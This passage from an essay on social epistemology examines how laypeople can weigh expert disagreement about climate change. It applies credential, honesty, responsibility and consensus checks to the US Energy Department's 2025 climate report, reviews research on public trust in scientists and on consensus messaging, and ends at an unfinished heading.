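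He still doubts that a novice can usually settle a dispute by counting the experts on each side. A smaller group may be more reliable and more independent than a larger one, and he would not believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. His doubts are strongest where the two sides are fairly even. He allows that the numbers might be enough when almost all the other experts agree with one side, a situation he considers rare. The surveys show that level of agreement on the human cause of warming.

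### Coady's reply

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle behind Goldman's argument, that people who depend entirely on someone else's opinion add no support to it. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with a weather forecaster. If sensible people in a town all trust the same forecaster because they know her record, their trust is a reason to believe her forecast. Even if they are bad at forecasting, they can be good at judging forecasters, which makes them meta-experts in Goldman's terms.

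Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, finds this persuasive and applies it to climate change. Climate scientists know who in their field is competent, so even if most of them had merely accepted the conclusions of a few colleagues, they would have made an informed choice about whom to follow. Alexandra thinks a layperson could therefore reasonably side with them against dissenters who had each studied the evidence.

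Coady is right that followers can add support, but only up to a limit. Suppose the novice thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be right 90 percent of the time or only guessing. On her word alone, he should be 70 percent confident in her forecast. If the town's trust proves that she is competent, his confidence should rise to 90 percent. A thousand more followers cannot raise it further, because they are evidence of her competence but have not checked the weather themselves.

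The example is also compatible with Goldman's inequality. From the novice's point of view, a forecaster who turns out to be right is more likely to be competent, and so more likely to have attracted sensible followers. But the example is a counterexample to the stronger principle that dependent opinions never count.

Alexandra's conclusion about climate scientists therefore depends on why they defer to their colleagues. Their agreement would be informative if each had examined the record of the colleagues they trusted, but not if most had joined in because others already had. Coady himself discusses information cascades, in which people who decide one after another ignore their own evidence because the earlier choices look convincing, so the judgments of the first few people can produce near-unanimity.

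### How many opinions a consensus contains

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what dependence costs. If n experts make errors that correlate with one another to degree r, averaging their opinions is about as informative as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) fully independent ones. For 100 experts, the results are:

- r = 0: 100 independent opinions;
- r = 0.01: about 50;
- r = 0.1: about 9;
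- r = 0.5: about 2.

This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured r for climate scientists, and the formula was designed for averages of numerical estimates, not for yes-or-no answers about the cause of warming. But it shows why adding people soon helps very little. At r = 0.1, 10,000 experts count as only about 10 independent ones. A new method whose errors have different causes would help more than adding another thousand scientists who use the old one.

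*Value of independence between experts*, a paper in social epistemology, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that groups are less likely to accept a false hypothesis when their members criticise it from a wider range of viewpoints. If so, a consensus that includes physicists, oceanographers and statisticians is stronger evidence than one of the same size within a single speciality.

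Agreement among consensus studies is stronger evidence when the studies are independent, and some of them overlap. Skeptical Science counts nine with similar results and treats their agreement as a strong sign that the conclusion is sound, but Cook's sample included the papers that Oreskes had reviewed, and Cook and Doran both worked on the 2021 survey. A survey and a literature review support each other better than two reviews of overlapping papers, because they can go wrong in different ways. Likewise, agreement among 32 academies that all relied on the IPCC's reports is weaker evidence than agreement among 32 separate investigations would be.

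### The charge of groupthink

Contrarians say that climate scientists agree because they train together, review one another's papers and shun people who dissent. The strongest version of this charge is that climate scientists would believe in human-caused warming whether or not it was true, so Goldman's condition fails for the whole field. Counting more scientists cannot answer the charge, because groupthink would produce the same 97 percent agreement.

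Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, provide some evidence that contrarians could use. They surveyed 3,367 people, including climate scientists and astrophysicists who study cosmic rays. Respondents rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that two equally well-informed experts could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data. Climate scientists averaged 3.6 and astrophysicists 4.8. Climate scientists were also more inclined to doubt that experts who rejected the dominant view were well informed.

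Beebe and colleagues suggest that climate scientists are wary because they often meet pundits posing as experts, while cosmic-ray research has larger gaps in its data. Scientists would also be quicker to doubt dissenters if their field had correctly settled a question. The survey therefore cannot show whether climate scientists are closed-minded or right. Its questions were about climate change in general, and 44 percent of the climate scientists reported expertise in biology, mainly ecology. Many of them were probably relying on their colleagues' judgment about the cause of warming.

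A better test is whether people with different data, methods and interests reach the same result. The finding that the world is warming passes this test well. The Russell inquiry produced its own temperature trend from public weather-station data, and satellite measurements of the air above the ground also show warming. John Christy, one of the best-qualified contrarians, helps maintain one of the satellite records. His record shows slower warming than surface thermometers do, but groupthink among mainstream scientists cannot explain the warming it does show.

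Agreement about temperatures does not establish their cause, which has to be tested separately. A brighter sun should warm both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere above it, whereas greenhouse gases should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. Measurements show a warming lower atmosphere and a cooling stratosphere, although ozone loss explains part of the cooling. ExxonMobil's scientists also reached the mainstream conclusion, even though their employer would have gained from a different one.

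Laypeople cannot check all of these measurements, but they can ask whether the evidence came from separate instruments and from people who would have preferred another answer. Forecasts of future harm are less independent, because many depend on climate models that share assumptions and sometimes code. Several models can therefore give similar results because they contain the same mistake.

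## A full run of the checks: the US Energy Department's climate report of 2025

On 29 July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, a 141-page report by John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had picked the five himself, and they worked as the Climate Working Group. All were well-known contrarians. Their report is a useful test of Anderson's method because the dated record of the argument over it shows what a layperson could have found out and when.

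On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding" that six greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains that the agency must regulate a pollutant once it has made such a finding. *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* (Waldman, 2026) reports that the EPA cited the Energy Department's report at least 16 times in its proposal.

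### What the authors dispute and what they accept

The Department of Energy's *Climate* page gives the main conclusions:

- US historical data do not support claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts have become more frequent or intense;
- warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good;
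- US policy would have undetectably small direct effects on the global climate, and these would take a long time to emerge.

The authors also argue that extra carbon dioxide helps crops and that climate models are unfit for making policy.

They do not deny that the planet is warming. Wright said in the press release that climate change is real. In *Some Thoughts on Our DOE Report Regarding CO2 Impacts*, Spencer (2025) accepts that rising carbon dioxide probably caused most of the recent warming, but he also writes that nobody knows how much of the long-term warming comes from human emissions. *DOE reframes climate consensus as a debate* (Waldman and Storrow, 2025) quotes the report's suggestion that scientists may have underestimated the sun's role in late twentieth-century warming.

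The group therefore expresses more doubt about the cause of warming than most climate scientists do, but it mainly disputes the forecast of serious harm. Its arguments about the costs of policy fall outside Anderson's climate claim. A layperson has to check several claims, and the five authors are not equally qualified to make all of them.

### Credentials

The Department of Energy (2025) published the authors' biographies with the report. A layperson could use these and publication lists on the web to place each author in Anderson's ranking.

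| Author | Doctorate and record | Approximate level in climate science |
|---|---|---|
| John Christy | Atmospheric sciences; built the first global temperature record from satellites with Spencer; lead author for the IPCC | (g), with some signs of (h) |
| Judith Curry | Geophysical sciences; 192 peer-reviewed papers; chaired her department at Georgia Tech for 13 years | (g), with some signs of (h) |
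| Roy Spencer | Meteorology; satellite record with Christy; led the US science team for a satellite instrument | (g) |
| Steven Koonin | Theoretical physics; member of the National Academy of Sciences; wrote a textbook on computational physics | (d) on computer modelling, (c) on most other questions |
| Ross McKitrick | Economics; has published on statistical methods in climate research | (d) on statistics |

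Three of the five rank far above most of the people who signed the Oregon Petition. McKitrick is also in his own field when he writes about the economics of climate change. Anyone who stopped at this check would have good reason to take the report seriously.

But the report has sections on crops, sea level, ocean chemistry and deaths from heat and cold, which are not the authors' specialities. Curry writes in *Climate science is baaaack* that one person took the lead on each chapter. When a reader of his blog asked who had written what, Spencer replied that everyone had contributed to every chapter. A layperson therefore cannot match the chapters to the people best qualified to write them.

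The same reader noticed a reference to neutralising "ocean alkalinity", and Spencer agreed that "alkalinity" was the wrong word and needed fixing. In chemistry, alkalinity means seawater's capacity to resist changes in acidity. An ocean chemist would probably have caught this small mistake, which also appears in the department's online summary.

Critics of the report could cover more subjects. *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) brought together more than 85 scientists, who wrote in teams about different topics. About 80 percent worked at universities, and they were evenly divided between early, middle and late career. Some contributed anonymously, so nobody outside the project can rank them. Curry complained that the section on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide did not come from the "A-team". Both sides include qualified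 people, so credentials alone cannot settle the dispute.

### Honesty

Koonin was chief scientist at the oil company BP from 2004 to 2009, which the department's biography of him mentions. Parenteau and Orford's *Pseudo-Science and Bad Law* adds that Spencer has advised the Heartland Institute and sat on the board of the CO2 Coalition, and that McKitrick is a senior fellow at the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank. The department left these posts out. Wright used to run Liberty Energy, an oil-field services company. These ties give a layperson reason for caution, but they are much weaker evidence than Willie Soon's contracts because they do not show that anyone paid for a particular conclusion.

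Spencer counters that politicians fund research into problems and not into "non-problems", so thousands of scientists depend on climate change remaining a threat. He also says that most of his own funding came from climate-related government money. His career fits this argument poorly, because the government kept funding him even though he doubted the threat.

#### Whether the authors misused other people's papers

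Carbon Brief, a climate news site, emailed the scientists whose work the group had cited, along with about 100 others, and asked whether the report was misleading. According to Public Citizen's *Technical Comment Response to DOE CWG Report* (2025), Carbon Brief published the resulting list of more than 100 false or misleading claims on 13 August. Curry (2025) replied in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*. She counts 100 comments from 56 scientists, with about a third coming from one person and covering less than two pages of text. She says that nearly all the comments alleged misleading statements, and that the factual errors were mostly misspelled names and faulty citations. She found several comments useful.

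Not all the scientists complained. Matt Burgess, an economist at the University of Wyoming, told Waldman and Storrow that the group had cited him accurately. Robert Kopp, who studies sea level, complained that the authors had picked out a single tide gauge. Andrew Dessler, whose research on deaths from heat and cold also appears in the report, said that what the authors write is generally correct but "carefully filtered". If he is right, a layperson who looked up the report's quotations would find them accurate and still be left with a false impression.

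The argument over the US Corn Belt is easier to follow because the two sides agree on some of the facts. The Energy Department's report points out that climate models predict more summer warming there than thermometers have recorded. Dessler and Kopp's team calls this cherry-picking, because the region covers less than 1 percent of the planet and changes in land use have held its temperatures down. Curry replies that the models do perform poorly there and that the region matters economically. Her reply justifies doubting the models' forecasts for farmers in Iowa, but not their forecasts for the world.

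Spencer's use of the IPCC's 2021 report is more troubling. He wrote on his blog that the group's report supports the view that no long-term change in severe weather can be tied to human emissions. A reader objected by quoting the IPCC's chapter on extremes, which states as an established fact that human emissions have made some extremes more frequent or intense. Spencer replied that his statement came from the IPCC and that the reader had been misled.

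Another reader suggested that the group was misusing a table from a different IPCC chapter, and quoted the climate scientist Tim Osborn, who had explained that the table shows only which changes have already "emerged", meaning that they exceed one standard deviation of the normal local variation. A change can be real without having emerged. If heavy rainfall increases by half a standard deviation at each of 100 weather stations, the change has not emerged at any of them. But if the stations vary independently, averaging them reduces the random variation to a tenth, and the same increase is then five standard deviations of the average. Spencer answered that the group had said exactly what the IPCC said in the context of that table. A layperson might not work out the statistics but could read the chapter on extremes and see that the IPCC does not hold the view Spencer attributed to it.

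#### What the emails revealed

In January 2026 a lawsuit made hundreds of the group's emails public, so laypeople could compare them with what the authors had told the press. Koonin had written in The Wall Street Journal that the report was "free from political influence". Spencer told Waldman that the authors were "kept in the dark" about how officials would use their work. But Spencer had written to the others in April 2025 that he hoped to raise enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the endangerment finding into question. Travis Fisher, the department adviser who organised the project, had told them that the EPA would wait for their report and include it in its rulemaking.

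McKitrick (2026) says in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report* that the authors never met the EPA's team or knew what it was doing. This could be true, because Fisher may have handled the contact. In another of the emails in the court records (Climate Working Group, 2025), Fisher assured the authors that they had "the ultimate pen". The emails do not show that anyone dictated a conclusion, but they do show that Spencer and the others knew which decision their work could influence, so his remark about being in the dark is hard to accept.

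McKitrick says critics misused the emails too. A DeSmog newsletter quoted him as wanting to "hold the readers' faces in it until their limbs stop twitching", as if he were describing propaganda. He says "it" was a 12-page set of extracts from IPCC reports, and that he was answering co-authors who had questioned the need for it. A layperson should read the whole email before holding the quotation against him.

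### Answering critics

The authors began work in early April 2025 and finished before the end of May, but the public learned of the group only months after it started. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* reports at least 18 secret meetings. According to Parenteau and Orford, the department sent the work to the EPA as soon as the authors finished. If so, officials were using it before outside experts had seen it, which is one of Anderson's signs that someone is avoiding accountability.

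McKitrick says the group was more open than the IPCC, which keeps its drafts secret and forbids reviewers to share them. He is right that scientific drafts are often confidential. But the IPCC names its authors years before they publish, so other scientists know whom to approach with evidence.

#### The internal review

Fisher sent the draft to eight reviewers, five from the department's national laboratories and three from its Office of Science. He told the authors on Saturday 19 July that he had asked the reviewers for comments by the end of Monday. After reading only the first reviewer's comments, he wrote that his "hunch" was that the authors would reject most of them. He advised the authors to treat their answers as the "opening salvo" in a long debate. The published report is dated 23 July.

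The reviewers raised some of the objections that outside scientists made later. One thought it misleading to describe how carbon dioxide helps plants without mentioning the drawbacks. Another objected to the claim that US tide gauges, taken together, show no acceleration in sea-level rise.

McKitrick told Waldman that the authors had carefully reviewed all the comments and revised the draft, and that the timeline was "a bit tight" but long enough. Curry described the changes as fairly minor. RealClimate's *A peek behind the curtain…* (2026) calls them trivial and the authors' written answers almost entirely non-substantive. So both sides agree that the review changed little. Whether it should have changed more is a scientific question, and laypeople could not read the comments until the court released them.

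#### Public comments and the long review

The Department of Energy's *Notice of availability* (2025) called the report a draft and invited comments. Curry reported more than 2,300 submissions by the end of the comment period on 2 September. She thought most of those she had read were cheerleading, attacks or posturing.

Dessler and Kopp's team submitted a review of more than 450 pages. A layperson can easily check one of its criticisms by counting citations. Nearly 11 percent of those in the Energy Department's report are to its own authors' work, and in two chapters the share is above a quarter. The average in the physical-science volume of the IPCC's 2021 report was 2.4 percent. The reviewers acknowledge that they had only 30 days and must have made errors of their own.

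Curry posted a reply on the day the review came out. She praised the reviewers for behaving like scientists, but said after skimming their work that she would not change any of the conclusions. She did respond to particular points. She had drafted a new paragraph on tornadoes and a new subsection on hurricane losses, and had cut several sentences about the sun after reading Carbon Brief's comments. Her response is very different from that of the denier in Anderson's whale example, who repeats a claim as if nobody had answered it.

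Curry's answer on sea level is less satisfactory. The authors had written that US tide gauges "in aggregate" show no obvious acceleration. The reviewers replied that a statistical analysis does show acceleration in the combined data for the contiguous United States. Curry cited a new paper that found no statistically significant acceleration at about 95 percent of the locations tested. But the dispute was about the gauges taken together, and acceleration too small to detect at single locations can still be clear in their average.

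Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who studies climate policy, thought that both documents had strong and weak parts. In his own areas, including extreme weather, he judged the Energy Department's report stronger and found several false statements in the review. A layperson who considers treating him as a neutral judge should take into account that the group had cited his research, and that RealClimate found in the emails that officials had briefed him about the project on 24 June, while it was still secret.

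#### The revised report

The department dissolved the group in early September because of the lawsuit. Curry promised in *Disbanded DOE climate group vows to continue work* (Waldman, 2025) that the five would carry on by themselves, answer the serious comments and produce a revised report. As of 21 February 2026, they had published neither the revision nor a full set of answers. McKitrick wrote that day that court-imposed conditions stopped them from working as a group, responding to the comments or publishing a revision. He said they were preparing answers individually and hoped to finish.

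If the conditions are as he describes, the silence is not evasion. The authors could still defend their work as individuals, as Christy, Koonin and McKitrick did when they debated Dessler at the University of Texas at Austin in early February. *Koonin's Continuing Calumnies* (Gavin, 2026), a RealClimate post, dismisses the debate as a rehash of the report. Since that is an opponent's verdict, a layperson would do better to check whether the authors addressed the published objections.

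The record on this check is mixed. The department kept the group secret, rushed the review and let the EPA use a draft that outsiders had not examined. Some of these failures were the department's rather than the authors'. Curry, at least, answered her critics in public, although she did not always address their points.

### Consensus

The surveys of climate scientists cannot refute most of this report, because they measured agreement about the cause of warming, not its severity. A layperson has to look instead at what scientific bodies have concluded about the harm from warming.

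The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence behind the endangerment finding in September 2025. Dessler and Kopp quote their conclusion that the finding "has stood the test of time" and that the evidence for it is now even stronger. Spencer had hoped that almost two decades of new science would call the finding into question, but the Academies concluded the opposite.

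The American Meteorological Society, of which Christy and Curry are fellows, said that the report had five "foundational flaws", including an unrepresentative set of authors and undue emphasis on a few findings. The society also said that climate change is harmful to humanity and that the threats are growing. Curry objected that the executive committee behind the statement included no recognisable climate scientists. This is a fair use of the credentials check, so the statement adds little to the National Academies' conclusion.

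Contrarians would say that such bodies are predictable. In one of the released emails, McKitrick predicted the National Academies would say that the report made some valid points but was biased and incomplete. RealClimate took this to mean that he almost understood the report's faults. It could equally mean that he thought the Academies would reject the report whatever it contained, so a correct prediction does not show which side is right.

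Mainstream scientists are more certain about some topics than others. The IPCC has high confidence that warming intensifies heavy rain but only medium confidence about rain from tropical cyclones. Both sides accept that the number of hurricanes reaching the US coast shows no trend. Dessler and Kopp's team points out that nobody expected one, and that the storms are growing stronger and bringing more rain. Economic damage is the least certain subject. Burgess thinks the group was right to stress how much economists disagree about it, but adds that "uncertainty cuts both ways", since the damage could also be worse than expected.

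Agreement among five qualified people is no evidence of a divided field, because Wright chose them. Four of the five were on a list of people who might challenge mainstream climate science, which the Heartland Institute sent to the EPA in 2017. If a fifth of climate scientists shared their doubts about severity, all five members of a randomly chosen group would share them only about once in 3,000 draws (0.2⁵). The 85 reviewers were not a random sample either, since they volunteered. The National Academies' conclusion is better evidence of what the field thinks than a comparison of five authors with 85 reviewers.

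### The court ruling and the EPA's final rule

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued the Energy Department in August 2025. In its complaint, the Environmental Defense Fund (2025) accused the department of breaking the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 by working in secret and choosing members who all shared one point of view. The act requires most outside groups that advise the government to meet in public and open their records. The department argued that the five had merely exchanged facts with officials.

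Judge William Young rejected that argument on 30 January 2026, ruling that the department had broken the law and that the group had given policy advice. McKitrick still denies that the group gave such advice, and Curry blames the department for mishandling the paperwork. The judge dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of evidence that it had broken the act. According to the Climate Litigation Database, he was also satisfied that releasing the records had made up for the earlier secrecy. He did not order the department to take the report offline.

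The EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway, on 12 February 2026. Its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* argues that the Clean Air Act gives the agency no power to set vehicle standards in response to global climate change. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* quotes a footnote in which the agency says it did not rely on the group or its report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". The agency describes the repeal as "a matter of statutory interpretation, not scientific analysis". *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* (Pillion, 2026) reports that the agency also says it "cannot resolve remaining scientific controversies" in the rule.

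McKitrick concludes that the EPA neither accepted nor rejected the report. He is right that the agency made no finding about the science, although the footnote shows that objections to the report also played a part. The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) expected the challenges to the repeal to reach the Supreme Court.

Neither decision shows a layperson whether the report is correct. The judge ruled on how the department had set up and run the group, and the same five people could have written the same report after lawful public meetings. The EPA's legal argument does not depend on whether greenhouse gases are dangerous, so neither the repeal nor the footnote settles whether the report is right. The lawsuit's main value to a layperson was the evidence it released about how the group had worked.

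### What a layperson could have checked, and when

On publication day, a layperson could see that three of the report's authors were accomplished climate scientists and that the report's claims about harm conflicted with the IPCC's. Under Anderson's rule, that conflict was reason enough to follow the IPCC wherever it reported strong agreement. Comparing the report with earlier US assessments was harder because the administration had closed the website that held them, on 30 June, although the Internet Archive kept copies. Checking the authors' honesty and their treatment of critics took much longer.

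| Check | Publication day, 29 July 2025 | After about a month, 2 September 2025 | After about six months, 30 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Mostly possible: biographies and publication lists were online | Also possible for the reviewers who gave their names | Little change |
| Honesty | Partly possible: past employers, think-tank posts and the IPCC's own text | Complaints from cited scientists, and Curry's answers | Emails about the report's purpose |
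| Responsibility | Hardly possible: the group had been secret, and critics had not yet replied | The long review and Curry's first reply | The internal reviewers' comments, the authors' answers and the court ruling; no revised report |
| Consensus | Possible for the main physical claims, from the IPCC's 2021 report | Statement by the American Meteorological Society | The National Academies' review |

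## Whether citizens apply the criteria

Anderson claims that citizens can judge climate experts, but she thinks many Americans are not inclined to do so. Her method requires people to look things up, which she concedes is a defect, because millions of people take in whatever news reaches them and never check it.

She cites discouraging Gallup polls. The share of Americans who said human activity had caused global warming fell from 61 percent in 2007 to 50 percent in 2010. The share who believed that most scientists thought the planet was warming fell from 65 percent in 2006 to 50 percent in 2010. The IPCC was becoming more confident over the same period.

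Anderson's last check is to find out how far scientists agree, so it matters what people believe about scientists' opinions. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities in the early 2020s, nearly six in ten Americans said that most scientists think global warming is happening. Only about a fifth to a quarter knew that more than 90 percent of climate scientists accept that humans are causing it. Many people know which way scientists lean but greatly underestimate how much they agree. Under Anderson's rule, someone who thinks that 60 percent of experts agree should suspend judgment.

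### Identical credentials, opposite conclusions

Some people have never looked for a consensus, and others have come across experts and dismissed them. Cultural cognition, a theory that the legal scholar Dan Kahan helped develop, attributes such dismissal to the fact that people tend to credit experts whose conclusions fit their own picture of a good society.

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman tested this on 1,500 American adults. They first measured each person's values on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to communitarianism, which gives more weight to the common good. Hierarchical individualists have reason to dislike climate warnings, because acting on them would mean regulating business. Egalitarian communitarians tend to welcome such regulation.

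The researchers then showed participants a photograph and the impressive academic record of a fictional author who had written about climate change. Everyone saw the same record, but the researchers randomly varied whether he described the risk as high or low. Participants said whether they considered him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, and Anderson reports the percentages who did.

| Author's conclusion | Egalitarian communitarians | Hierarchical individualists |
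|---|---|---|
| Global warming is a high risk | 89% | 23% |
| Global warming is a low risk | 51% | 86% |

The two rows would be the same if people had judged the author by his credentials alone, but changing his conclusion shifted hierarchical individualists' judgments of him by 63 percentage points and egalitarian communitarians' by 38. Both groups used the conclusion to judge the expert, when Anderson's method requires the reverse. The egalitarian communitarians were closer to mainstream science, but trusting experts they agree with could mislead them on another subject. The researchers found the same kind of division over nuclear waste and concealed handguns.

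It is less clear that values directly caused the division. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that experiments of this kind can't easily separate a wish to protect one's values from ordinary reasoning based on different prior beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks that 80 percent of people with such a record are trustworthy on climate change, and that 90 percent of the trustworthy ones consider the risk high, while the untrustworthy ones are equally likely to say high or low. When an author says the risk is high, she should be 88 percent confident that he is trustworthy (0.72/0.82). When he says it is low, she should be only 44 percent confident (0.08/0.18). A man who shares her other beliefs but thinks that 90 percent of the trustworthy ones consider the risk low should be 44 percent confident in the first case and 88 percent in the second.

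The two people in this example differ in what they already think experts believe, perhaps because they follow different news. Neither is protecting their values. Few Americans come to climate change without opinions of their own, as Goldman's novice does.

If people reject experts because they have wrong beliefs about the field, accurate information about the consensus should change at least some minds, but if they are defending their values, they may resist that information too.

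### What laypeople look for in an expert

People seem able to make distinctions like Anderson's. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, asked 237 people to read a made-up blog post in which a scientist described testing a drug meant to improve thinking. The readers then rated him on pairs of opposites such as "honest–dishonest". Their answers fell into three groups, which the researchers named expertise, integrity and benevolence. In a later experiment with 137 people, all three ratings changed when the researchers changed the information about the source.

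Expertise and integrity correspond closely to Anderson's assessments of expertise and honesty. Benevolence, meaning good intentions towards others, differs from epistemic responsibility, because a kind scientist can still ignore objections. The first group of readers was also young (25 on average) and well educated, so the result shows what such people can do when a researcher asks them to rate someone.

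*Consistent effects of science and scientist characteristics on public trust* (Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald, 2024) reports a larger experiment on what affects the ratings, with 8,441 participants in Brazil, China, Germany, India, Mexico, Poland, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United States. Participants read short, news-style summaries of fictitious findings. The researchers varied the scientist's gender, nationality and public activism, as well as the discipline and impact of the research. Participants rated the scientist's competence, honesty and responsibility, then judged the research.

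Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people trusted female scientists and scientists who engaged in activism more than other scientists. They also trusted high-impact research more, but it made no difference whether the scientist came from their own country. The results varied little between democracies and autocracies.

These ratings resemble Anderson's three assessments, but the features that raised the ratings are not on her lists. A scientist's gender is not evidence of her reliability, and an important finding can be wrong. The experiment did not vary the signs Anderson recommends checking, such as a funder with a stake in the answer or a failure to answer critics. It therefore shows that irrelevant features can influence people's trust, but not whether people would use the relevant ones if they saw them. The activism result suggests that contrarians who call climate scientists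 activists will not always damage the scientists' standing.

### Trust in scientists and in climate scientists

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). National averages ranged from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt, so no country had low trust overall. The score combines 12 questions about four qualities, three of which resemble Anderson's criteria.

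| Quality | Average score | Example | Nearest criterion in Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 78% say scientists are qualified to do high-impact research | Expertise |
| Integrity | 3.58 | 57% say most scientists are honest | Honesty |
| Benevolence | 3.55 | 56% say most scientists care about people's well-being | None |
| Openness | 3.33 | 42% say scientists pay attention to others' views | Epistemic responsibility |

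People are least convinced that scientists listen to the public's views. This differs slightly from Anderson's criterion of epistemic responsibility, which concerns how scientists answer other competent inquirers. But most laypeople never see scientists reply to one another in journals, so they may have little other evidence for judging whether scientists meet it.

Many of the same respondents also rated scientists who work on climate change. *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ratings for 69,534 people. Climate scientists averaged 3.50 and scientists in general averaged 3.62. The standardised difference (d) was 0.12, which means the gap was about 12 percent of the typical spread of individual answers. If the ratings were bell-shaped, a randomly chosen rating of scientists in general would be higher than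 a randomly chosen rating of climate scientists about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

Climate scientists received lower trust ratings than scientists in general in 43 countries, higher ratings in six and similar ratings in 19. The gap may come partly from the survey's design, which used one question to measure trust in climate scientists and 12 to measure trust in scientists in general. When Ghasemi and colleagues compared the single question with only the questions about openness, climate scientists were rated above scientists in general.

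In 29 countries, conservative views were linked to lower trust in scientists, and more strongly for climate scientists than for scientists generally. In 11 others, they were linked to higher trust, again more strongly for climate scientists. A separate study of 26 countries, described in Columbia University's *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum*, found the widest left–right gap in wealthier democracies and English-speaking nations. This pattern suggests that people learn from their country's politics which experts belong to which side.

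American conservatives do not distrust scientists as a group. According to PsyPost's *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States*, the most conservative participants in one study rated their trust in scientists at an average of 4.93 out of 7, compared with 5.75 for the most liberal. The researchers tried several messages designed to raise conservatives' trust, and none worked.

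Some people may also distrust climate scientists because they feel shut out of science. *Preregistration: Alienation and Trust in Climate Scientists in the US* (2026) sets out a plan to test whether people who are cut off from science by institutions, social circles, geography or lack of information trust climate scientists less. If they do, their distrust would come from being cut off rather than from faulty reasoning, and better arguments about the evidence might do little to reduce it.

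### Telling people about the consensus

The largest international test of consensus messages involved 10,527 people in 27 countries. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) told some of them that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement fairly well (d = 0.47). By the calculation used above, there is about a 63 percent chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the message would give a higher estimate than one who didn't. Adding that most climate scientists also consider climate change a crisis brought no further benefit.

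The message had much less effect on people's own beliefs about climate change (d between 0.06 and 0.10), and it did not directly increase support for public action. Many participants probably accepted human-caused warming already, so their beliefs had little room to change, though the small effect might also mean that people don't follow Anderson's rule even when they know of a consensus.

The message worked better on people with right-leaning views and on those who trusted climate scientists less, partly because their initial beliefs about scientists' opinions were less accurate. This favours the explanation based on prior beliefs over cultural cognition, the idea that people's values make them reject such information. It does not rule out cultural cognition, since accepting a fact about scientists' opinions is easier than changing one's own.

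Citizens also have to resist misleading claims about experts. In a 2017 paper, John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker tested inoculation, which means explaining a misleading technique to people before they meet it. They showed about 400 Americans material based on the Oregon Petition. On its own, the material made strong supporters of free markets less accepting of human-caused warming, and people with little support for free markets more accepting. It did not have this polarising effect on participants who had first read how the tobacco industry used fake experts. The warning gave them a form of the credentials check to use on a list of impressive names.

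More recent evidence supports combining the two approaches. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) describes an experiment on 13,000 Americans. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary, the most successful message told people about the scientific consensus and warned them about fake debates meant to undermine it. The researchers report that no message increased donations to environmental causes, and conclude that messages alone are unlikely to change costly behaviour.

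#### Twenty attempts to raise trust

*Preregistration: Megastudy testing 20 information interventions* (2026) describes another American study, which will compare 20 ways of raising trust in climate scientists. The researchers fixed the design in April 2026, before collecting any data. They will assign each participant at random to one of the 20 interventions or to a neutral text about neckties, baseball or dances. Participants will then rate climate scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness on scales from 0 to 100. They will also divide real money between themselves and the American Meteorological Society. About a week later, the researchers will question people from the five most successful groups again.

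Several of the interventions give people information that Anderson's or Goldman's checks would call for.

| Check | Information in the intervention |
|---|---|
| Expertise | The instruments and computer models that climate scientists use |
| Honesty | How much funding climate science receives, and from whom |
| Epistemic responsibility | How peer review works |
| Consensus | How far climate scientists agree |
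| Track record | How accurately old climate models predicted warming |

Two other texts resemble arguments from earlier checks. In an interview reproduced in the study's *Questionnaire*, the climate scientist Douglas Maraun says that climate models underestimated summer warming in Europe, and that scientists traced the error to changes in air pollution. This is an example of epistemic responsibility. According to another text, insurance companies lose money if climate projections are wrong, so they have a reason to use accurate ones. This resembles the evidence from ExxonMobil's scientists, because insurers' interests also do not depend on climate scientists being right.

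Other interventions try to raise trust by different means, such as a quiz called "Which Type of Climate Scientist Are You?", which is meant to make people feel that they share climate scientists' values. If the quiz works, a similar one about contrarians might work too, so higher trust in climate scientists would not show that people had become better judges of experts. To test that, researchers would also have to show participants some untrustworthy experts and see whether trust in them falls. Ghasemi and colleagues warn that uncritical trust isn't necessarily beneficial.

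### Balanced reporting

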